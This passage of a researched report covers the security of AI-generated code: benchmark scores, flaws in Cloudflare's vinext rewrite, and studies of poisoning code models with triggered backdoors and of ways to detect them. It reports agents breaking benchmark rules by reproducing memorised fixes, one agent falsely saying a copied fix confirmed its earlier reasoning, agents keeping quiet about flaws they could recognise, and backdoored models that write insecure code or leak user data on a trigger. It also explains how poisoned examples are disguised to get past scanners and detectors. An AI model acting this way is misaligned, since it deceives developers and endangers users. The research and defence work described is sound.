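| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

The first row comes from Zhao and colleagues, and the rest come from Endor Labs. Endor Labs removed some tasks it considered unfair, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.

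The top score on Compagna's leaderboard rose from 24.0% in early June to 37.4% in September, though he says progress on security has been slow. Scores also depend on the harness. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a secure pass rate of 29% for the earlier Fable 5 in the Cursor harness. The same model scored 19.6% in Claude Code.

Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, points out that Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, of which 67 were secure, and that a developer who sees only the functional tests can't tell which 67. The whole run cost $672 in model usage. Haynes estimates that having engineers review all 156 patches would cost $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour. On these figures, a patch costs a few dollars to generate and $50 to review. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells an alternative to this kind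 of review, but review would still cost more than generation at other hourly rates. Even a fivefold increase in model costs for threat modelling and review would therefore be cheap if it prevented many flaws.

These rates don't apply to every library a team might replace. Checkmarx acknowledges that the benchmark's tasks were selected because the insecure version is the natural way to build the feature, and that the rate on ordinary code is probably lower. If a team replaced 120 small libraries, perhaps 10 of them would do something comparably risky, such as checking passwords or sanitizing untrusted text. If the agent worked from descriptions alone and did as well as Fable 5.1, about 6 of those 10 replacements would have a serious flaw after passing their functional tests. The benchmark can't be used to estimate how many of the other 110 would have one.

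### Fixes that models remember

SusVibes uses public projects, so a model may have seen the fix during training. An agent that reproduces the fix from memory passes the test without working out how to make the feature secure. Endor Labs' instructions prohibit this, as well as looking up the fix on the web or in the project's history. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) counts 182 confirmed violations across the leaderboard, 137 of which involved memorised fixes.

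The evidence in those cases is often strong. Some agents reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, word for word, or included the CVE number of a vulnerability that nobody had mentioned. In six other cases, an agent found a copy of a fixed version among the project's files. One agent copied the fixed version exactly and wrote that it confirmed the agent's earlier reasoning, although the record of its work contains no earlier draft.

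The leaderboard counts a solution as a failure if reviewers confirm that the agent memorised it. This rule moves Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5, because it lowers Opus 5's secure pass rate from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%. Reviewers confirmed no memorised solutions from GPT-6 Astra.

Neither figure exactly measures an agent's skill. The lower one counts a memorised solution as a failure even if the agent could have found a secure solution unaided. It may also count as successes some solutions that the agent remembered but wrote differently enough to avoid detection.

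When a model rewrites a library, a fix it recalls from its training data protects the program as well as one it works out itself. So the higher figure may be the better guide for a well-known library whose fixes were public long before the model's training ended. The lower figure is more relevant to obscure libraries and recent fixes. But developers can't rely on a model to recall a fix, because agents often reproduced flaws whose fixes were public.

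Compagna also found scoring errors. Endor Labs had been counting how many tests failed instead of checking which ones. In one task from the image library Pillow, a patch was counted as secure even though it had failed the only security test. He then rechecked most of the earlier results.

### How the choice of task changes the result

Most SusVibes tasks involve large projects, while Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers a narrower test with 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each task, the model completes a single function from a comment describing it, and a scanner that Veracode sells then checks the result for one of four kinds of flaw. The scanner found no flaw in 55% of results across all models, and in 70–72% of those from OpenAI's reasoning models.

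The results varied widely by type of flaw. The models avoided SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes a database command, 82% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, only 15% of the time, and log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records, 13% of the time. Whether code has either of the last two flaws depends on where the text came from and where it ends up, which a single function may not show. Some of the code Veracode counted as insecure might therefore be safe in a program that had already cleaned the text.

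Veracode says code security has barely changed in two years, whereas Endor Labs' results show a clear improvement. Both can be right, because Veracode averages many models and published its figures before the latest models came out. Veracode's finding that more than 95% of the code was correct refers only to syntax, and code with correct syntax may compile and still do the wrong thing.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents with five models on 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects. These languages give programmers direct control over memory, which makes some serious mistakes easier. All the projects use OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The best agent wrote code that was both correct and secure for 23.8% of the tasks. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations old,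 so current agents would probably do better.

At the other extreme, *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) gave agents short, self-contained Python problems, and about 80% of their working code was secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1 on SusVibes. A security rate from one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

### Agents that repeat a flaw they have fixed

Guo and colleagues tested whether correcting an agent once improves its later work, which would help a team that replaces many libraries. They used Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the model Qwen3.6, and built 14 sequences of tasks. In each sequence, an agent wrote working but insecure code, saw the failing security tests and tried to fix the code. If it succeeded, it later received other tasks where it could easily introduce the same kind of flaw.

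The agents fixed the first flaw 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they produced the same kind of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, nearly the same rate as agents that had never seen the first task (27.5%).

This is partly because a model's weights don't change while someone is using it. A new session starts with only the instructions and notes the harness has saved. All three harnesses could save notes, but no agent recorded the fix unless asked to.

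Keeping the fix in the same conversation cut the recurrence rate from 36.7% to 13.9% when the next task was a variant of the first problem. It didn't help with different problems prone to the same kind of flaw. Asking the agent to write a note worked about as well on the variants, but the notes often described particular functions instead of a general rule.

General rules alone weren't much better. Supplying all 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, lowered the rate from 27.5% to 24.2%, which could be chance. Rewriting the relevant principle for the type of code lowered it to 16.7%. Guidance written for the exact task lowered it to 6.9%, but writing it requires knowing about the danger in advance.

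Guo and colleagues then built a system, PRECEPT, that revises the principles based on an agent's failures and keeps a revision only if it makes new code more secure without breaking too much of it. PRECEPT reduced recurrence to 11.5%. On new kinds of problem, it raised the share of working code that was secure from about 80% to at least 97%. These gains are large, but the researchers were testing their own system, on short problems and mainly with one model.

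Correcting a flaw in one file doesn't remove the same mistake from others, and agents may also copy flaws from nearby code. A team replacing 120 libraries should therefore add what it learns from each flaw to the instructions for the remaining replacements, and make those instructions specific to the type of code. It also needs to test each new replacement.

### Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js

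The best-documented security failures in a large rewrite come from vinext, which Cloudflare announced in February 2026. Vinext is a replacement for Next.js, a framework for building websites with the JavaScript library React. Vercel makes Next.js and sells hosting for sites built with it. Cloudflare, which sells competing hosting, wanted these sites to run easily on its own network.

According to Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, one engineer and an AI model rebuilt Next.js as vinext for about $1,100 in model usage. LeadDev reports that the project started as a weekend experiment by an engineering director, who used Claude in a harness called OpenCode. In *Cloudflare — How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (2026), sysdesign-wiki reports that the work took more than 800 sessions and that vinext covered 94% of the Next.js 16 API.

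Vinext had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests, many taken from Next.js's test suite. It also relied on Vite, an existing tool for building websites. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who estimated that Vite makes up about 95% of vinext, which would make the rewrite much smaller than the headline suggests. Another commenter doubted that a person could have read the code in a week.

Faulkner's introduction says customers were already using vinext in production. The announcement later describes the project as experimental, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls it use-at-your-own-risk. Readers who saw only the introduction could easily have thought vinext was ready for a public site.

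Within days, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced on X that Vercel had found seven vulnerabilities in Cloudflare's new framework, which it rated as two critical, two high, two medium and one low. Rauch offered Cloudflare help with security. At the same time, Vercel published a guide to moving sites from Cloudflare to Vercel, according to Node.js Tech Stack's *Vercel Uncovers 7 Vulnerabilities in Cloudflare's New Framework*. Vercel had a commercial reason to look for flaws and publicise them, but a separate security company found some of the same ones.

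That company was Hacktron, which sells AI-driven security scans. Pedhapati and Jaiswal report in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext* that Hacktron's scanner produced 45 findings overnight. They checked the results by hand and published 24, with four rated critical and seven high. They warn that the scanner often gets the severity wrong but say the critical ratings were justified. Four of the problems show different ways a rewrite can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

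| What vinext did | What the tests missed |
|---|---|
| Could mix up data from visitors who used a site at the same moment, including their login sessions | The tests sent one request at a time |
| Could save one user's private response and show it to others | Next.js avoids this with a rule that is in neither its documentation nor its tests |
| Decoded web addresses in more than one place, so the access check and the page router could disagree about which page a visitor wanted | Each part worked correctly when tested alone |
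| Skipped a site's access checks on addresses used by other programs, unless told otherwise | No test checked that the default setting matched Next.js |

Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that Cloudflare began releasing fixes after Vercel had reported some of the problems. Pedhapati and Jaiswal sent their own findings through three channels. They received no acknowledgement through GitHub or the bug-reporting service HackerOne, and had no permission to publish, but they saw the fixes appear in vinext's public code. Cloudflare had already said that the project was experimental.

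### Why tests of function don't carry over security fixes

Functional tests check that a program does what its developers want for ordinary users. Security fixes usually change how the program handles input that ordinary users would never send. A rewrite can therefore match the original on every functional test and still lack a security fix.

Haynes gives an example from Vyper, a compiler for programs that run on blockchains. An old version stored the new length of a list before copying the list's contents, which could let a program write outside the memory set aside for the list. The fix reversed the two steps. He says the code would still pass every functional test in the project if the steps were swapped back, because the lists in those tests come out right either way.

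Developers sometimes write a new test when they fix a vulnerability, and anyone who reuses the project's test suite inherits that protection. SusVibes depends on these tests, and Zhao and colleagues left out fixes without them. When there is no test, the fix may exist only as a line or two in the source. An agent working from the documentation and tests then has no way to know that the line is needed, as happened with Next.js's rule about private responses.

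PentesterLab (2026), which sells security training, compares these lines to scars left by past attacks. Its example of a human rewrite is url-parse, a small JavaScript library meant to be a simpler way to interpret web addresses. It became very popular and then had six published vulnerabilities in under two years, many involving unusual addresses that older parsers already handled safely. PentesterLab recommends going through the original's security advisories and writing a test for each relevant flaw. This is good advice, but it can recover only published fixes. The Next.js rule seems to have developed from problems in real use, so the advisories might not have included it.

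### Comparison with human programmers

Next.js has had similar flaws. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a group of vulnerabilities that the React team and Vercel disclosed in May 2026. Some let attackers bypass access checks or put harmful content in saved responses. The tracking site stack.watch lists 55 published vulnerabilities in Vercel's products in 2026, up from 9 in 2025. One from November was in the part of Next.js that saves responses.

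These numbers don't show whether Next.js is safer than vinext. The increase could mean that Vercel's code got worse or that more people were looking for flaws, and the total includes other Vercel products. In a fair comparison, the same people would search both programs with the same tools for the same length of time.

SusVibes doesn't provide a fair human baseline either. Zhao and colleagues chose the tasks because the original developers had made a mistake. Those developers' first versions passed the functional tests but failed the security tests on every task, so their secure pass rate was zero, compared with 37.4% for Fable 5.1. Other programmers given the same tasks might have avoided many of the flaws.

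Chen and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks couldn't fairly compare agents with people because they didn't recreate the situations in which people had introduced vulnerabilities. They start each task from the point in a project's history where a developer added the flaw. The agent then has the same starting point as the developer, but the selection problem remains because the tasks still include only cases where the developer introduced a flaw. To measure how often people write vulnerable code, researchers would need to give the tasks to programmers who hadn't seen them or use features chosen without regard to whether the original had a flaw.

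A developer who is about to replace a library needs to compare the replacement with the library's current version, which includes years of fixes, rather than its first version. In SusVibes, the fixed human versions pass all the tests by design. On about half of the tasks, Fable 5.1 wrote working code that failed the security tests. A team that used such code in place of the fixed version would reintroduce a vulnerability.

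Agents compare better when the original code is young or few people have examined it. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that, in their experience, first versions written by people are just as fragile. Replacing a small helper that nobody has audited may therefore lose very little security. The loss is likely to be greatest with software like Next.js, which has had years of attacks and repairs. Vinext also reproduced most of Next.js's features, so it gained little of the safety that comes from leaving out unused ones.

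## How poisoned training data can affect generated code

As far as anyone knows, the flaws in vinext and in the agents' work on SusVibes were accidental. A model can also write vulnerable code because someone planted material in its training data for that purpose. Researchers have studied this attack, called data poisoning, on code models since 2021, and it has worked on models with up to tens of billions of weights. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case involving a widely used coding model.

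### How altered examples change a model's code

Given text x, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation y. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average of −log P(y | x) over the training examples. If programmers usually handle a task securely, the model learns to give secure code a high probability for that task. If someone adds examples in which insecure code follows a particular context, the model learns that link too, because the calculation does not depend on who wrote an example or why.

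The trigger is the context that leads the model to write insecure code. The model still learns from ordinary examples to write ordinary code in other contexts, so the change can be limited to the trigger context. Some researchers study poisoning without a trigger, where the model writes insecure code whenever it gets a certain kind of task.

The number of altered examples may matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose a context appears in 90 altered examples and 10 clean ones. A model that copied frequencies exactly would write insecure code 90% of the time in that context. Adding a million clean examples that never contain the context would make the altered share of the data tiny but leave the 90% unchanged. Real models generalise from one context to another, so the added clean examples can lower that rate somewhat.

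Different people can alter the data at each stage of training. Pretraining uses a huge collection of text and code, mostly from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page might contribute to it. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose such as completing Python code. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, and companies usually prepare much of that data privately.

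### Early attacks on code models

Roei Schuster and colleagues published an early attack of this kind in 2021. They assumed that the attacker could add files to the public code a company used for training. They poisoned two systems that suggested code as a programmer typed, one based on OpenAI's GPT-2, and got them to recommend an insecure encryption setting. The insecure code was plainly visible in the altered files, so an ordinary scanner could find it.

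Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, tried to make the altered files harder to recognise. They assumed an attacker who could change some of the public code used for fine-tuning, and they tested models with 350 million and 2.7 billion weights. They altered 0.2% of the fine-tuning data and asked the smaller model for ten completions of each unfinished program. With the 2021 method, at least one of the ten was insecure for 41.9% of the programs. The figure was 41.3% for one of the new methods and 20.4% for TrojanPuzzle, which was the hardest for scanners to spot. With 50 completions per program, TrojanPuzzle's figure rose to 38.5%. A developer who accepts the first suggestion would face a lower risk than any of these figures.

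Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeBreaker in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. They again assumed an attacker who could put files in public repositories that others would use for fine-tuning, but they also assumed that the victim would check both the training data and the generated code. They used GPT-4 to disguise the insecure code, and got versions of it past five scanners and GPT-4 itself.

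The main test used a flaw that allows cross-site scripting. When the trigger was present, 24–49% of completions were insecure, depending on the kind of trigger, the disguise and the length of training. When it was absent, 0–20% were insecure, and the backdoor would be much easier to notice at the upper end of that range. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on a standard programming test, so a team choosing a model by its test scores would have had no warning.

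### Attacks on newer and larger code models

The models in all three studies are now old, and most were tiny by current standards. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) repeated the attacks on newer open models with 7 to 34 billion weights to test a way of detecting poisoning. They altered 1–5% of the fine-tuning data, far more than the 0.2% in *TrojanPuzzle*. The attacks still worked on these more capable models, but the experiments don't show that they work with as little poisoned data.

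In *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls much more, fine-tuning an open coding model on their own data and publishing the result as a secure model. The researchers tested models with 14, 32 and 70 billion weights, using between 13,638 and 32,706 training examples for each of five types of flaw. In the attack's most successful case, the 32-billion-weight model wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when the trigger was present, while its scores on two programming benchmarks fell by less than 6%. The attack withstood two methods of retraining the model and a scanner that checked its output.

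That 95% doesn't apply to an attacker who can only post code on the web. This attack is closer to XcodeGhost, the counterfeit copy of Apple's development software. Developers can avoid it similarly, by getting the model from the company that made it and checking that the files match the company's originals.

Agents can take harmful actions as well as write harmful code. *SilentCall* (2026) describes open models fine-tuned to respond to a trigger by sending out a user's data through an extra tool call, while giving the user the same answer as before. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. When these outnumbered clean ones, the agents made the extra call even without the trigger.

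### The 250-document result

Most earlier work on poisoning pretraining data expressed the attacker's control as a percentage of the data, often 0.1%. Large models seemed protected, because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models more data, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more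 than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The 250 documents had about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, and the 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The poisoned documents made up about one training token in 620,000. At the 0.1% share assumed in earlier studies, the attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

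This shows that a large amount of clean data doesn't reliably dilute a small amount of poison, but the experiment didn't show that 250 documents can make a coding model write insecure code. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first training the model to do a task. It's also a crude behaviour, since any nonsense will do. Insecure code has to fit the surrounding program and still work, which may take more examples to teach. They list this as an open question, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's most capable models.

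Researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

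The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They gave models a backdoor by training them to write secure code for one kind of prompt and vulnerable code for another. They then applied the safety training that companies used at the time, including examples of good behaviour, rewards for it, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests.

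Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the models and inserted the backdoors themselves after pretraining. Their experiment showed that ordinary safety training might fail to remove such backdoors, but it didn't show that an outsider could plant them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later, more specialised form of training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger.

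Further training on clean data may also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained an open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued pretraining on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they couldn't explain the pattern from only three cases.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. In the study, the attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the later training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to teach the models to follow instructions, behave safely and carry out tasks on a command line. The backdoor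 was meant to make the agent run one fixed command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

| Weights in the model | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a widely used agent may meet a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. It can give much higher success rates than a single attempt would. For example, an attack that worked 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). A developer who asks a model to rewrite a library and keeps the first working answer is closer to the single-attempt case.

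Developers therefore can't rely on clean post-training to remove poison introduced during pretraining. The poisoned agents also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and almost never produced the command without the trigger. The attack succeeded more often in larger models in every set-up, but the models had at most 4 billion weights, so these results are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

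The amount of poison was also large, since 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts with the less effective trigger. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. This figure is rough because it came from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents, enough to produce gibberish, may achieve little when the behaviour is more complex and the model goes through further training.

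Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what the agent can reach. These measures would help against a malicious command, but an insecure function does its damage later, after the developer has released it in a product. The experiment also used the same command every time. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether poisoned pretraining data could make a finished agent add subtle flaws tailored to each program.

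### The DeepSeek-R1 test and the lack of confirmed cases

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when prompts contained some terms that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike gave the model coding tasks and varied irrelevant details, such as who the program was for. Without those details, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, whose weights DeepSeek had published, so a filter in DeepSeek's online service can't explain the difference.

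A backdoor could produce this pattern, but so could unintended effects of training. Chinese rules require AI services to follow the government's political line, so DeepSeek may have trained the model to avoid certain subjects and, without meaning to affect code, made its answers worse whenever those subjects came up. CrowdStrike suggested an effect of this kind and did not claim that DeepSeek had made the code insecure on purpose. The model may also have picked up associations from its pretraining data that nobody chose.

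The test measured only the model's output. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence of what DeepSeek's staff did, such as altered training examples or internal records. The result matters to developers whatever its cause, and they can avoid this particular effect by leaving the customer's location and politics out of the prompt.

No case of poisoning has been confirmed in a widely used coding model, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Outsiders can't search the leading models' training data for altered examples, and a few deliberate flaws would not stand out among a model's ordinary mistakes.

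But attackers may also not have bothered. They would have to get their documents into the training data, wait months for a model to be released and hope that the effect survived, whereas attackers poisoned LiteLLM in a morning with a stolen password. Getting documents into the data may be the easier part. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Victoria Graf and others, which found that planted content can get through realistic systems for collecting web pages.

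### Screening the training data

The company that trains a model can check the data for poisoned examples before using it. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers on attacks and defences, reports that defending against backdoors often involves finding unusual examples, removing them and retraining the model.

A company can also run a vulnerability scanner over its training code. Aghakhani and colleagues found that a single existing scanner rule caught every file altered by the 2021 method. Removing every file the rule flags would also remove honest mistakes of the same kind, which might make the model's code more secure even without an attack. But the later attacks were designed to get past such scanners, so this result applies only to attackers who don't try to evade detection.

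A screen also has to catch nearly all poisoned documents. If 250 are enough to cause some effect and 2,500 reach the company, a screen that removes 90% still lets 250 through. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Screening is worthwhile, but it doesn't prove that a model is clean, and users usually can't check how well the company did it.

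### Scanning a model through its answers

The 2026 study by Yan, Arora and colleagues introduced CodeScan, which needs only a model's answers and so can run without the company's help. The user names the types of flaw to look for and supplies 20 harmless, unfinished programs for each. CodeScan then tries many first tokens for the missing code and has the model continue from each one. If a token starts code that an attacker taught the model, the model tends to complete that code whatever the surrounding program, even without the trigger. When many answers share the same structure, CodeScan uses another model to check whether the shared code has the flaw.

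The main test of CodeScan used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with 7 billion weights. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and correctly recovered the insecure code from 81 of them. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean models, or 7.4%. An earlier method designed for ordinary text wrongly flagged 19 of the clean models, mainly because clean models also repeat a lot of standard code. CodeScan took about an hour per model on average.

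This is a very good result for models known to have a high chance of being poisoned, but it would be less useful in practice if few models are poisoned. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned. At the same error rates, scanning 1,000 models would flag the poisoned one and about 74 clean ones, so someone would have to investigate about 75 models to find the poisoned one. Scanning each model for more types of flaw would probably cause more false alarms. CodeScan also won't look for the flaw the attacker chose unless the user names it.

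*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (2025) ranks pieces of text by how often they recur in a model's answers. The malicious text was among the top five candidates in about 98% of scenarios. This narrows the search, but someone still has to recognise which candidate is malicious.

### Scanning the weights

Other scanners examine the model's internal workings, so they need its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, since poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned data especially well. It then tests whether any fragment makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt or give unusually predictable answers, both signs of a trigger.

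*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

Poisoning that makes a model write insecure code is harder for the scanner to detect, because the model can write the same flaw in many different ways and its answers don't have to become predictable. The scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six models trained to write insecure code.

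A scan can also fail when an attacker expects it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that reads a trigger from the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. It failed on all 16 backdoors from an attacker who had adapted to it, and adapting did not make the attack less effective. A high detection rate on existing backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a scanner would catch an attacker who had studied it.

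Researchers disagree about how much a defender has to know in advance. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because a model contains a vast number of harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when asked to. Searching for every such rule would produce endless false alarms. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors, and assume that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about.

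The argument is too strong for backdoors with a fixed response, which Microsoft's scanner often found without that knowledge. It is more convincing for insecure code. CodeScan gets its good results by asking the user which flaws to look for, and someone replacing a library usually has some idea of which flaws would matter most.

### Checking the code instead of the model

Developers who can't get a model's weights can still check the code they receive, and newer models are much better at checking it. Yan, Arora and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to find the flaws in 300 pieces of vulnerable code disguised in the same way as CodeBreaker's.

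| Model doing the check | Code disguised to get past scanners | Code disguised to get past GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 89% |

When the researchers named the flaw and asked whether it was present, both newer models found at least 98% of the flaws. All 300 pieces of code were vulnerable, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how often these models would raise false alarms about safe code.

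The disguises were also designed to evade scanners and GPT-4, which gave the newer models an advantage. In one test, Yan, Arora and colleagues had GPT-5 disguise the code to evade GPT-5, then trained a model on it, and CodeScan still recovered the insecure pattern. One success is encouraging but doesn't settle whether checkers will keep catching new disguises. For now, a developer who has a newer model review regenerated code has a good chance of catching the disguised flaws that GPT-4 missed in 2024, even if no one finds out how they got there.

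## How flaws and backdoors carry over into later code and later models

Catching a flaw in one piece of regenerated code solves little if the flaw keeps coming back. Thompson's backdoor did, because every compiler built with the altered one inherited it, even when the source was clean. No model is known to pass on a backdoor in exactly this way, but an agent can copy flaws from code it reads, a new model can learn them from an older model's output, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions can write flaws into them.

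### Existing code as a template

Agents read the surrounding code before they write, which helps them match its structure and style. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) tested whether agents also copy the vulnerabilities in that code. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only how secure the existing code was.

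In 96 of the tasks, an agent had to write a backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server. These tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming languages. The project started either empty or with up to five finished applications that did other jobs. These existing applications either were secure or had the kinds of vulnerabilities that the new one could also have. The agent didn't need the existing applications for its task, and the prompt didn't mention them.

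The researchers also made 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects. They removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory flaw and asked the agent to write that part from a short description. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

The researchers used a secure pass rate like the one in SusVibes, averaged over several attempts at each task. Backend code counted as working if it passed functional tests. C and C++ projects only had to build, which is a much weaker requirement, and the security test was a single input known to trigger the old flaw.

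Compared with an empty project, insecure code nearby lowered the secure pass rate on the backend tasks by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure code nearby raised it by 4.4 points, a gap of 7.8 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap averaged 35.4 points across five models. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose secure pass rate fell from 91% with secure code nearby to 42% with insecure code nearby.

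The effect was probably larger in C and C++ because an agent can't do those tasks without studying the rest of the project. For the same reason, there was no version without related code, so it's unclear how much of the 35.4 points came from the insecure code hurting and how much from the secure code helping. With only 20 pairs, the average could be quite different in other projects.

Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. The agents rarely gave a warning without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5's final message mentioned the possible flaw for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's never did.

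So the agents often knew how to avoid the flaw but didn't use that knowledge while writing. Kabanov likewise found agents that named the right defence in a threat model and then left it out of the code. However, the 69.9% comes from reviews of vulnerable code only, so it doesn't show how often an agent would also report bugs in safe code.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the C and C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, left a gap of 11 to 32 points. In the backend tasks, agents warned about copying bugs also benefited less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on existing code, whether it was good or bad.

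### What a rewrite takes from the original

Sun and colleagues did not test library rewrites. But an agent that can see a library's source while rewriting it depends on existing code at least as much as the agents in the C and C++ tasks did. Telling the agent to match the original's behavior exactly also resembles the style instruction that widened the gap. A rewrite will therefore probably keep many of the original's security fixes and many of its undiscovered flaws.

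Whether the agent should see the original source therefore depends on the library's condition. Showing it the current source should help with a library like Next.js, which has had years of repairs, because some of those repairs appear nowhere else. If the library has been neglected, its source may do harm, and a specification with a list of known dangers may be a better starting point.

A team that replaces 120 libraries should also consider the order, because the agent reads the first replacements while writing the rest. In the ETH Zurich tests, neighbouring code had little effect when its flaws couldn't occur in the new application, so a flawed date formatter is unlikely to affect a password checker. The first replacement of each risky kind deserves the most careful review, because later ones may repeat its flaws.

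It also makes sense to have the agent review its code as a separate step. If it found 70% of the copied flaws and fixed all of those correctly, 30% would remain.

Sun and colleagues warn that copied flaws could accumulate as each one becomes an example for later work, although they tested only one step of that process. It would be much easier to stop than Thompson's compiler backdoor, because the flaws are in the source, where people can see them, and the agent hasn't changed. Once developers have corrected every copy, the project contains no flawed examples for the agent to imitate.

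### Training on another model's output

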